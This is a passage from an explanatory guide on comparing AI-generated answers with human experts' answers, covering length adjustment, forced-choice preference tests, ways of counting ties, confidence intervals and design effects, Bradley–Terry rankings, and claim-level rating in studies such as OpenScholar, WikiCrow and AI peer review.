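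α covers everything that isn't in Δx, including tone, polish and any other cue that the evaluator didn't measure, so it doesn't measure the advantage in content alone.

### How adjusting for length can remove content

An answer may be longer because it is padded or because it makes more correct points, and the regression can't separate the two. Suppose that every correct point takes 30 words, that nobody pads, and that judges favour the answer with more correct points. On a typical question, the model makes five points in 150 words and the expert makes three in 90. The difference in length is exactly 30 times the difference in points on every question, so length predicts the judges' choices as well as the points do. The regression gives α = 0, and the evaluator reports that the model won only because it wrote more, even though the judges chose its answers for their correct points.

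In Ozcan and Allaf's orthodontic data, Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words and Claude's 265. Gemini scored 0.192 points higher than Claude on a five-point scale, but 0.065 points lower once the regression included word count. They used linear regression because they were predicting ratings rather than choices, but the logic is the same. They conclude that most of the difference between the models came from length. They also write that the longer answers covered more of the patient's question and gave more concrete examples, and length correlated most strongly with the comprehensiveness scores, at 0.84. Adjusting for length therefore removed some of the comprehensiveness that the orthodontists had been asked to reward.

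Both figures are worth reporting because the raw one describes the answers patients would receive and the adjusted one estimates the result if the answers were equally long. Evaluators could test whether judges reward length itself by adding sentences that add no information to some answers and checking whether the scores rise.

### Contract-law answers held to human length

Salinas and colleagues used both matching and adjustment in their law study, so its method is a useful example even though the subject isn't science. The sixteen professors had supplied sample answers with the questions they proposed. The middle half of these ran from 50 to 108 words, with an average of about 90. The researchers told both models to stay within that range, aim for 90 words and go up to 155 only if the question required it. They also told the models not to use bullet points, repeat the question or sound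 as if they had done research.

The researchers then lightly standardised the typography of all the answers. They kept encouraging remarks such as "This is a great question!" because many professors had written them too, and they warned the judges that such remarks did not mean a model had written the answer.

The same professors judged the answers. Each saw 150 to 200 pairs in random left-right order, never including their own answers, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They made 2,918 comparisons on the forty questions, some of them between the two models. These covered only 754 different pairs of answers, so they provide less information than 2,918 separate pairs would.

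All sixteen judges preferred the models to the professors overall. The models' average win rate was 75.33%, and even the judge least favourable to them chose them 56% of the time. On average, 3.53% of the judges who saw a model's answer flagged it as harmful, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. This difference is harder to attribute to a preference for fluent style, because a judge who merely likes one answer's style has little reason to call the other harmful.

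To find out how much style contributed, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer: length, organisation, nuance, legal references, confidence, readability and teaching devices such as questions to the student. A program calculated these from the wording without assessing whether the law was right. Length was the strongest predictor of winning, despite the word limits. Its coefficient was 0.634 for each standard deviation of log length, so making one of two otherwise evenly matched answers one standard deviation longer would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Answers that were more readable or used more teaching devices were more likely to lose. Organisation made no measurable difference, perhaps because the instructions had ruled out bullet points.

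Salinas and colleagues used only these features to predict which answer would win. Their regression did not include which answer came from the model, so it has no α for the model's advantage. Instead, they sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and checked how often the models actually won. The models consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group where the features favoured them least. Salinas and colleagues infer that content probably accounts for part of the preference.

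This is a reasonable inference, and the gap may understate the role of content, since the effect of any extra points in a longer answer can be attributed to length. But the seven features don't capture everything about style. A professor writing in a hurry may produce clumsy sentences that a readability formula doesn't detect. The professors had only about three minutes for each answer, so haste may account for some of the models' lead.

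The blinding also has weaknesses. The professors knew that some answers came from models and that the study was comparing models with their profession. Salinas and colleagues report no check on whether the professors could tell the answers apart. The judges appear to be co-authors, because the paper lists sixteen authors from outside Stanford, at fourteen institutions, which matches the panel. The judges in Hannover were co-authors too.

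The researchers invited sixty professors, and sixteen volunteered. Of the sixteen, 38% taught at one of the country's top fourteen law schools, compared with 22% of everyone invited. The volunteers may also have been more interested in AI than the professors who declined, but the researchers could not measure this. No students took part, so the study can't show whether the answers that professors preferred would help anyone learn contract law.

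## Running and scoring a forced-choice preference test

The contract law professors had to choose one answer from every pair, but the scientists who judged OpenScholar's answers could also call a tie. The win rate depends on whether ties are allowed, how the question is worded, what scale judges use to record the strength of a preference, and how evaluators divide the pairs among judges and count the verdicts.

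### Wording the question and the options

A judge asked "Which answer is better?" has to decide what "better" means. In the earthquake example, a judge who imagines a newcomer reading the answers may choose Answer 2 because it explains more, while one who imagines relying on the answer in a lecture will reject Answer 2 for its error about mid-ocean ridges. Naming a reader and a purpose in the question removes some of this ambiguity, but the result then applies only to that purpose.

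*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between answers from two randomly selected models. It has no expert answers, but it uses the same procedure on a large scale, collecting 20,832 votes from 102 researchers in its first phase. The studies below word the task differently.

| Study | The judge's task | Options |
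|---|---|---|
| *OpenScholar* | Choose the better answer | Either answer, or a tie if they are equal in quality |
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three reports by overall quality | Gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Choose the answer that best meets the need for information | Either answer, a tie, or both bad |
| Salinas and colleagues (law) | Choose the answer to give a student | Either answer, no tie |

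A forced choice makes judges state even a slight preference. But a judge who sees no difference must still pick an answer, and may go by length or position on the screen. Allowing ties avoids this, but some judges call ties much more readily than others. Hwang and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs if a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. They describe the lenient rule as half-credit for such cases. Half-credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit, but one-sided ties clearly caused much of the disagreement.

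A tie can also mean that both answers are excellent or that both are useless. SciArena separates these cases with a "both bad" button, which researchers pressed 587 times, compared with 1,746 ordinary ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a study of three sets of votes between models, found that 30–40% of the comparisons were draws, and that draws were about 1.4 times as likely when the question was very easy or highly objective. The study suggests that ties often reflect the question more than the answers. For example, two models of very different ability may both answer an easy question well.

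Evaluators can also ask judges how strong their preference is. Suppose six judges slightly prefer the model's answer and four strongly prefer the expert's. The model's win rate is 60%, even though the judges who chose the expert had stronger preferences. If a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 2, the expert leads by 8 to 6. But the weight of 2 is arbitrary, and with a weight of 1.5 the two would tie. Judges also differ in what they call "strong". The safest approach is therefore to use the strength ratings as a supplement to the win rate and to publish how many judges chose each option.

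### Allocating the pairs

An evaluator who can collect 300 judgments could have one judge for each of 300 questions or three judges for each of 100. The first plan usually gives a more precise win rate, because three verdicts on the same two answers partly repeat one another. The second shows how much judges agree. A compromise is to give most questions to one judge and a random sample to two. Zhao and colleagues did this by having a second researcher judge 400 of the comparisons, 100 from each of four disciplines.

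Each judge should see every system about equally often. If the judge who most dislikes long answers handles most of one system's pairs, that judge's taste will look like a weakness of the system. Every system should also answer the same questions. Otherwise, one may win more often just because its questions suited it.

When some questions get more judges than others, the evaluator should average the verdicts on each question before averaging across questions. Otherwise a question with three judges counts three times as much as a question with one, and fields where judges were easier to find get extra weight.

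Judges also need enough time. OpenScholar's judges took an average of five minutes to read two answers, score both on several qualities and choose between them. The experts Hwang and colleagues recruited took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three long reports. Five minutes is enough to notice that an answer covers more material, but hardly enough to look up its sources.

### OpenScholar against the experts

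OpenScholar retrieves passages from 45 million papers, drafts an answer, comments on the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises it. The developers ran this procedure with GPT-4o and with a much smaller model they had trained themselves, which has about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also tested GPT-4o alone, without retrieval. All three systems answered the 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine for which experts had written answers.

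Sixteen experts judged the answers, and twelve of them had also written answers for the study. None judged answers to their own questions. Having written answers may have made the twelve more sympathetic to their colleagues' work, or better at recognising it. One to three judges saw each comparison, depending on who was available, and agreement between judges was 0.68.

| System | Average length in words | System preferred | Tie | Expert preferred |
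|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 579 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o alone | 281 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

The experts' answers averaged 290 words. *OpenScholar* reports that the answers from its two OpenScholar versions were 2.0 and 2.4 times as long. Its developers chose not to rewrite either side's answers to make them more similar. GPT-4o on its own, without access to papers, wrote about as much as the experts and clearly lost. Most of the references it gave did not exist.

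To find out whether length explained the 70%, the developers picked 50 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar's answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged about 333 words. Judges preferred them to the experts' answers, or called a tie, on 75% of the questions. Counting ties, the figure for the full answers is 76.8%, so shortening them made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that the system did not win by length alone. But the 75% doesn't show how often the short answers won outright. If judges called ties as rarely as before, the short answers won about 68% of the time, but if a third of the verdicts were ties, they won only 42%. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Judges often commented that they wanted more detail from both the shortened answers and the experts' answers.

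The developers also analysed 59 of the explanations judges gave for their preferences. Coverage was a key factor in 29% of them, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%. These add up to 73%, so at least a quarter of the explanations had none of the four as a key factor.

One comparison, on how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles, shows how judges traded off these qualities. The expert described three methods in a compact answer, and OpenScholar with GPT-4o wrote a longer one. The judge gave the model's answer 5 out of 5 for coverage and 4 for relevance, and the expert's answer 4 for coverage and 5 for relevance. The judge preferred the model's answer for its detail but complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques, a fault that would matter to anyone following up the references.

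*Nature* published the study in February 2026. The abstract, which Price (2026) reproduces in *Journal Article*, gives the same preferences, rounded to 51%, 70% and 32%. The answer lengths seem to have changed. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the experts.

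The models were already old by then. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, and the University of Washington mentions in its announcement a successor to OpenScholar, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do, but they are still a good example of scoring.

### Three ways to count a tie

The 8B system's win rate depends on how ties are counted. It is 50.8% if only outright wins count, 50.8 + 12.3/2 = 57.0% if each tie counts as half a win, and 50.8/(50.8 + 36.9) = 57.9% if ties are dropped.

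| System | Wins only | Ties as half | Ties dropped | 95% interval, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 51% | 57% | 58% | 48% to 66% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 73% | 75% | 65% to 81% |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% | 39% | 37% | 30% to 47% |

The first figure, "preferred 51% of the time", is the one in the *Nature* abstract. If judges call ties 12.3% of the time, two evenly matched sides would each win only 43.9%, so the 8B system was about 7 points above parity, although 51% can easily be misread as an even result. With the other two methods, parity is always 50%.

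Counting each tie as half a win estimates what a forced choice would have produced if undecided judges had chosen at random, which they might not have done. If they had always picked the longer answer, and the model's answer was always longer, the model's win rate would have been 63%. If they had always sided with the expert, it would have been 51%. Dropping the ties shows only which side judges favoured when they had a preference, and it discards more data the more ties there are. It is best to choose one method before seeing the results and to publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can calculate the results under the other methods.

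### How precise the win rate is

To put an interval around the 57%, we treat each question as a random draw from all the questions that the experts might have asked. Each question gets a score of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average score is 0.57, and the variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average:

0.508 × 1² + 0.123 × (½)² − 0.5695² = 0.214

If the 108 questions are independent and each provides one score, the standard error is √(0.214/108) = 0.045. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 48% to 66%. This range is consistent with parity between the 8B system and the experts (50%), but also with the system winning almost two thirds of the time.

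Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that a common shortcut, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives intervals that are too wide when some scores are fractions. Here the difference is trivial because there are few ties: the shortcut gives 47.6% to 66.3% instead of 48.2% to 65.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the normal approximation behind both formulas is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. This test has only 108 questions, but its win rate is fairly close to 50%, where the approximation works best, and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, is similar at 47.5% to 65.9%. The choice of method would matter much more with a win rate of 95% or with only 20 questions.

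The intervals for the other two systems exclude 50%. The experts beat GPT-4o alone and lost to OpenScholar with GPT-4o. To compare the two OpenScholar versions, the evaluator should take the difference between their scores on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. This removes the effect of a weak expert answer, which helps both versions. Even without pairing the scores this way, the interval for the 16-point difference is about 5 to 28 points, so the version with GPT-4o did better.

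Evaluators can use the same arithmetic before the test to work out how many questions they need. If the true win rate is 57%, they need about 350 independent questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a 50% win rate. OpenScholar's experts took almost an hour to write each answer, which explains why few studies are that large.

### Several judgments of one question

Showing each pair of answers to more judges is an easy way to get more judgments, but it may add little information. If an expert's answer misses the point of the question, for example, three judges will probably all prefer the model's, and evaluators will learn little more from three verdicts than from one. The same problem arises when evaluators compare several answers from one model with the same expert answer.

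Suppose each question receives m judgments, each with variance σ², and that any two judgments of the same question have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the judgments were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

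For example, if three judges had each seen all 108 questions and the win rate was still 57%, there would be 324 judgments.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 324 | 51.9% to 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 162 | 49.8% to 64.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 108 | 48.2% to 65.7% |

An evaluator who ignored the correlation would use the first row and report that the system had beaten the experts. The second row is more realistic. OpenScholar's judges agreed about 68% of the time, compared with about 41% if they had chosen wins, ties and losses at random in the 8B system's proportions. This suggests a ρ of very roughly 0.5, and the interval then barely includes parity.

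The effect can be much larger. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34 points.

The formula requires equal numbers of judgments per question and the same correlation everywhere. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains, the usual regression with a random effect for each group of related items also assumes an equal correlation within groups. OpenScholar's one to three judges per comparison already break the first condition. Resampling by question, a form of the *bootstrap*, avoids both:

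1. Keep all the judgments of a question together.
2. Draw 108 questions at random from the 108, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the win rate for this new set.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times. The middle 95% of the win rates is the interval.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes this method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites research by Messing showing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

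Resampling by question still treats the questions as independent, although OpenScholar's 108 expert answers came from only twelve people. If one of them wrote poor answers, all nine of that person's questions favour the model. Even a correlation of 0.1 among answers by the same writer gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8, which widens the 8B system's interval to about 45% to 69%. Twelve writers are also too few for resampling by writer to work well. It is better to recruit more writers and ask each for fewer answers.

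### The Bradley–Terry model

The win rate is enough to compare two competitors. When there are more, an evaluator may want to place them all on one scale, particularly if some pairs have been compared more often than others. The usual tool for this is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

It assumes that odds multiply. If judges prefer model B to model A at odds of 3 to 2, and A to the expert at 2 to 1, they should prefer B to the expert at 3 to 1. Under this assumption, each competitor needs only one number. Let sᵢ, the strength of competitor i, be the odds that i beats the expert, so that the expert's own strength is 1. The odds that i beats j are then the odds that i beats the expert times the odds that the expert beats j, which is sᵢ × (1/sⱼ) = sᵢ/sⱼ. Turning odds into a probability gives:

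P(i beats j) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing. Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a competitor ten times as strong is rated 400 points higher.

To estimate the strengths, we look for the values that make the observed results most probable. Let wᵢ be competitor i's total wins and nᵢⱼ the number of times i met j. The logarithm of the probability of all the results is the sum of wᵢ ln sᵢ over competitors, minus the sum of nᵢⱼ ln(sᵢ + sⱼ) over pairs. Setting its derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives:

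wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for i, so the best strengths are those for which every competitor's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Rearranging gives a rule for finding them, which *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies to research proposals:

new sᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)]

Suppose an expert and two models meet in 300 comparisons (the results are invented).

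| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model A and the expert | 90 | A wins 50, the expert 40 |
| Model B and model A | 110 | B wins 60, A 50 |
| Model B and the expert | 100 | B wins 60, the expert 40 |

The expert has 80 wins in total, A has 100 and B has 120. We start with all strengths equal to 1. The expert's new strength is 80/(90/2 + 100/2) = 0.842, A's is 100/(90/2 + 110/2) = 1, and B's is 120/(110/2 + 100/2) = 1.143. We put these values back into the rule and repeat. We scale each row of the table so that A's strength is 5, which makes the rounds easier to compare.

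| Round | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.21 | 5 | 5.71 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 5 | 5.91 |
| Final | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The model predicts that B beats the expert 6/(6 + 4) = 60% of the time, which matches the result. The other two pairs also fit exactly, because these results were chosen to make the odds multiply. If the expert's Elo rating is 1000, A's is 1039 and B's is 1070.

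The basic model does not allow for ties. Zhao and colleagues counted half the ties as wins for each side, while *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed the same votes without the ties. Davidson's 1970 version, described in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), makes the chance of a tie proportional to √(sᵢsⱼ), so ties are most likely between equally strong competitors. With two competitors, it gives the same ratio of strengths as dropping the ties, which is 50.8/36.9 = 1.38 for the 8B system. Evaluators can also add terms for other influences, such as answer length. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis, adds one for judges' tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

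The model also makes predictions about pairs that judges never compared. Each OpenScholar system was compared only with the experts. If the experts' strength is set to 1 and a tie counts as half a win, the strengths are 1.32 for the 8B version and 2.76 for the GPT-4o version. The model therefore predicts that the GPT-4o version would beat the 8B version 2.76/(2.76 + 1.32) = 68% of the time. This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply.

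### When a single ranking misleads

Suppose the same three competitors had produced different results.

| Pair | Earlier result | New result | Model's prediction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A against the expert | 50–40 | 65–25 | 56% for A |
| Model B against model A | 60–50 | 75–35 | 55% for B |
| Model B against the expert | 60–40 | 45–55 | 60% for B |

The expert still has 80 wins, A has 100 and B has 120. The fitted strengths depend only on these totals and on how often each pair was compared, so they are again 4, 5 and 6. The ranking puts B first and the expert last, although the expert beat B in 55% of their direct comparisons.

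Such cycles can occur when judges compare different pairs on different qualities. They may prefer A to the expert's answer for its detail and B to A for its clarity, but prefer the expert's answer to B because it exposes a mistake in B. CLINB's judges often produced circular preferences about climate answers, and *Who is a Better Player* (2025) found cycles among language models playing board games. Comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair, as in the table, will reveal the problem.

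An overall ranking can also hide differences between subjects. In the SciArena ratings of January 2026, OpenAI's o3 was first overall and first in natural science and engineering, but Claude Opus 4.1 was first in the humanities and social sciences and Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare. GPT-5.1 scored 1161 in natural science and 996 in the humanities and social sciences. It had been in only 200 comparisons across all four disciplines, so some of that difference is probably due to chance.

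Small leads at the top of a ranking are fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing a few votes can change which models come first. The 47 models in SciArena form 1,081 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 54 false positives. Evaluators who report many pairwise comparisons need to correct for the number of comparisons. If the question is only whether one model matches the experts, they can skip the ranking and report that model's win rate against the experts.

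## Rating answers blind, one quality at a time

A win rate shows how often judges preferred the model's answer to the expert's, but not whether either answer was any good. A judge who rates each answer separately, first for accuracy and then for completeness, can report that both are wrong, or that the model's answer is more complete but contains more mistakes. As in a preference test, the judge shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

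Suppose someone asks why we always see the same side of the Moon. The expert writes that Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until it turned exactly once per orbit. The model's answer also gives Earth's gravity as the cause, and adds that a slight wobble lets us see about 59% of the surface over time. But it includes the false claim that the Moon has stopped rotating; the Moon turns about once every 27 days. Judges rate both answers from 1 to 5 (the ratings are invented).

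| Quality | Expert | Model | Model's lead | Weight | Lead × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 2 | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Coherence | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the regression for length, each weight is how much a one-point lead changes the log-odds. The last column adds up to 0.6, so the model wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 65% of comparisons despite its poor accuracy. If accuracy had the same weight as the other two qualities, 0.5, the column would add up to zero and the test would be a tie.

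These weights follow a pattern in real data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, includes a regression of this kind, in which coherence and completeness were the strongest positive predictors of preference and factuality had only a moderate effect. However, software scored the qualities, and if it measured factuality badly, factuality may look less important than it was.

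The win rate depends only on which answer is rated higher. If every rating in the table were one point lower, both answers would be worse, but the model would still win 65% of the time. Experts in *ResearchQA* (2025) could choose "both bad", which identifies some of these cases but doesn't show what is wrong with the answers.

### Designing the scale

Each question to the judge should cover only one quality. A judge asked whether an answer is "accurate and clear" has no good way to score one that is clear but wrong. It also helps to define each point on the scale (*anchoring*). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists rated the significance of criticisms from peer reviews on three levels. "Significant" meant that acting on the criticism would meaningfully improve the paper, "marginally significant" covered matters such as typing errors, and "not significant" meant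 that the review would be better without the criticism.

Anchors don't make judges equally strict. Two scientists using these definitions chose the same level only 59.9% of the time. In *ResearchQA*, experts judged that an answer "completely" covered a point 12.3% of the time, while a model judge using the same scale did so 26.0% of the time. If one judge rates the model's answers and another rates the experts', a difference in strictness will look like a difference in quality. The same judge should therefore rate both answers to a question.

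A *ceiling effect* occurs when most answers get the top score or close to it, which leaves little room for a better answer to score higher. If the experts average 4.8 out of 5, even a perfect model can lead by only 0.2 points. A trial run with a few answers will reveal the problem, and harder questions or a stricter standard for the top score usually solve it.

*Halo effects* are harder to detect. A judge who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything, so the separate ratings may all reflect one overall opinion. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared machine-written literature surveys on their outline, content and references. The survey that won on content also won on outline in 69.4% of cases, but on references in only 55.6%. *SurveyLens* suggests that tidy headings influenced the verdicts on content. But a writer who understands a subject may also organise it better, and the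 figures fit both explanations.

Another possible example is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 US physicians compared answers from four AI systems on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. One system, OpenEvidence, came first on all five. In the main analysis, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and by 38.8 points on quality of sources, its largest lead. But the physicians in this analysis saw no citations, so they may have relied on guidelines mentioned in the text or assumed that an answer they liked had good sources. Half of the ratings took about two minutes or less, which is little time to read two answers and compare them on five qualities.

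Length seemed to affect even judgments of accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave the longer answer, its wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 7.1 points, but when it gave the shorter one, its losses exceeded its wins by 20.9 points. Part of this gap may come from differences between opponents, since GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer and also had the lowest ratings.

Evaluators can reduce halo effects by having a different group of judges rate each quality, or by having judges rate all the answers on one quality before starting on the next. They can also split an answer into individual claims and have judges rate each claim without seeing the rest.

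### Whole answers or single claims

A judge can check a single claim against a source and mark it right or wrong, whereas an accuracy rating of 4 for a whole answer might mean one serious error or several small ones. Rating claims individually also shows where the errors are. But it doesn't account for omissions or relevance, so an answer made up entirely of true but irrelevant claims would get a perfect score. It also usually counts a wrong date as heavily as a mistake about the mechanism.

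The result also depends on who picks the claims. Hwang and colleagues had experts choose five to eight central claims from each research report and check whether the citations supported them, while a model judge made its own list of claims. When the experts and the model were later given the same claims, they agreed on whether the citations fully supported the claim in 69% of cases.

The failure rate also depends on how long a passage evaluators treat as one claim. Suppose 5% of sentences lack support in their sources, independently of one another, and a passage fails if any of its sentences does. Then 5% of one-sentence passages fail, but about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of three-sentence passages do. Failure rates for two sets of answers are therefore comparable only if evaluators divided both sets in the same way.

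### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

The best-known study to rate single claims in this way compares PaperQA2's gene articles with Wikipedia's. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used its literature-search system, PaperQA2, to build WikiCrow, which writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. WikiCrow queried PaperQA2 separately about a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, then combined the answers and added an overview. An article cost about $4.48.

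The researchers compared the two sources in these steps:

1. They sampled 500 statements from Wikipedia's articles on 240 genes, leaving out stubs (very short, unfinished articles).
2. They matched each one at random with a statement from WikiCrow's article on the same gene.
3. They removed web formatting and replaced every reference with a number in the same style, because the original reference formats would have revealed the source.
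4. They shuffled the statements and gave 200 to each of four experts, who could follow links to the cited papers.
5. The experts marked whether each statement had a citation and whether it was correct according to the source cited. They earned $10 per statement, and a bonus for doing more than fifty by a deadline.

The experts graded 375 statements. The percentages below leave out 35 that did not apply, for example because the source was inaccessible.

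| Result | WikiCrow (171 statements) | Wikipedia (169 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |

WikiCrow's share of unsupported statements was 11.4 percentage points lower than Wikipedia's, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 20 points if the statements are independent. Forty statements went to more than one expert, and the experts agreed on 31 of them. WikiCrow's articles were longer, averaging 1,219 words to Wikipedia's 890. If statements in both were about equally long, a WikiCrow article would contain roughly a quarter fewer unsupported statements than a Wikipedia article, although its rate per statement is about half Wikipedia's.

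The researchers told experts to judge statements only "as cited", so a true statement counted as unsupported if the cited paper did not contain it. A link to a database also counted as a failure if readers had to work out the fact for themselves. The researchers found that 12 of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements, and 26 of Wikipedia's 42, contradicted their sources, went too far beyond them or had no support in any of the citations given. Most of the others probably had support in another source the article listed, or cited a source that was too broad. The study mainly measured whether the citations supported the text, although Skarlinski and colleagues describe WikiCrow's articles as "significantly more accurate" than Wikipedia's.

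Wikipedia is also a different kind of baseline from an expert commissioned for a study. Volunteers write its articles over many years, and nobody had asked them to support every sentence or told them how the experts would grade it. WikiCrow's instructions required it to cite its sources throughout, and an expert given the same instructions might have cited far more carefully than the volunteers did. But many readers use Wikipedia, and its editors weren't rushing through a paid task. The comparison therefore shows that WikiCrow could improve on an existing reference work, but it doesn't show that WikiCrow could write better than a specialist.

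Skarlinski and colleagues nevertheless write that PaperQA2 outperformed PhD students and postdocs at summarising, although none of them wrote a summary. The team recruited nine people who had or were studying for PhDs, but for a separate multiple-choice test. PaperQA2's answers were right more often than theirs (85.2% against 73.8%), but it declined more questions and got about the same share of all questions right (66.0% against 67.7%).

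Checking claims against citations has since become standard, though models now do most of the checking. Hwang and colleagues list twelve benchmarks for long research reports, including OpenScholar's. Ten measure how well citations support claims, and all twelve use a model as the judge. Using a model makes it practical to check thousands of claims, but its mistakes can affect the results.

### Rating each point in a peer review

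Claim-level rating works for opinions as well as facts. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also read the papers' code and search the web.

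The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. This order stops an impressive but false criticism from earning credit for significance. A criticism that got the top mark at every step counted as "fully positive".

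Two of the AI criticisms show why the steps matter. One, from Claude Opus 4.5, was that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper described a correction for it, so the criticism was incorrect. The other, from GPT-5.2, was that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. This was true, but the scientist who rated the criticism called it irrelevant, because physicists at CERN normally keep such details within the collaboration.

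For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst human reviews overall and said which AI reviews matched or exceeded them.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance, 0 to 2 | Enough evidence | Fully positive | Whole review at least equals the best human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
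| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | |

On single criticisms, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer. But GPT-5.2's whole review was worse than the best human's on 51.4% of papers, and better or tied on the other 48.6%. The two results match closely on how the three models rank against each other but not on how they compare with the best human, though the study describes the results as closely matched.

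The number of criticisms probably explains much of the difference. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews had no limit. The best human reviews received 544 fully positive ratings across the study and GPT-5.2's received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many good points from the human. The percentages don't show this, because leaving out weaker points raises a reviewer's percentage. On the team's website, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study* confuses the two measures when it concludes that AI reviewers "raise more issues". They raised far fewer, but a larger share were significant.

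Totals also don't fully explain how the scientists compared the reviews. GPT-5.2 had only slightly more fully positive ratings than the worst human reviews, which had 244, but the scientists thought its review was at least as good as the worst human one on 73.4% of papers. The worst human reviews also contained many more poor criticisms, which may have counted against them.

Most papers had about three human reviews, so a model as good as the human reviewers would beat the best of them only about 25% of the time. GPT-5.2's 48.6% suggests that its reviews were better than a typical human's, unless ties made up a large share of that figure.

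The judging was hardly blind, because each AI criticism had a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the human ones were ordinary prose. The question about whole reviews also asked specifically about the AI reviewers. The instructions required the models to supply quotations, which may have raised the AI scores for evidence.

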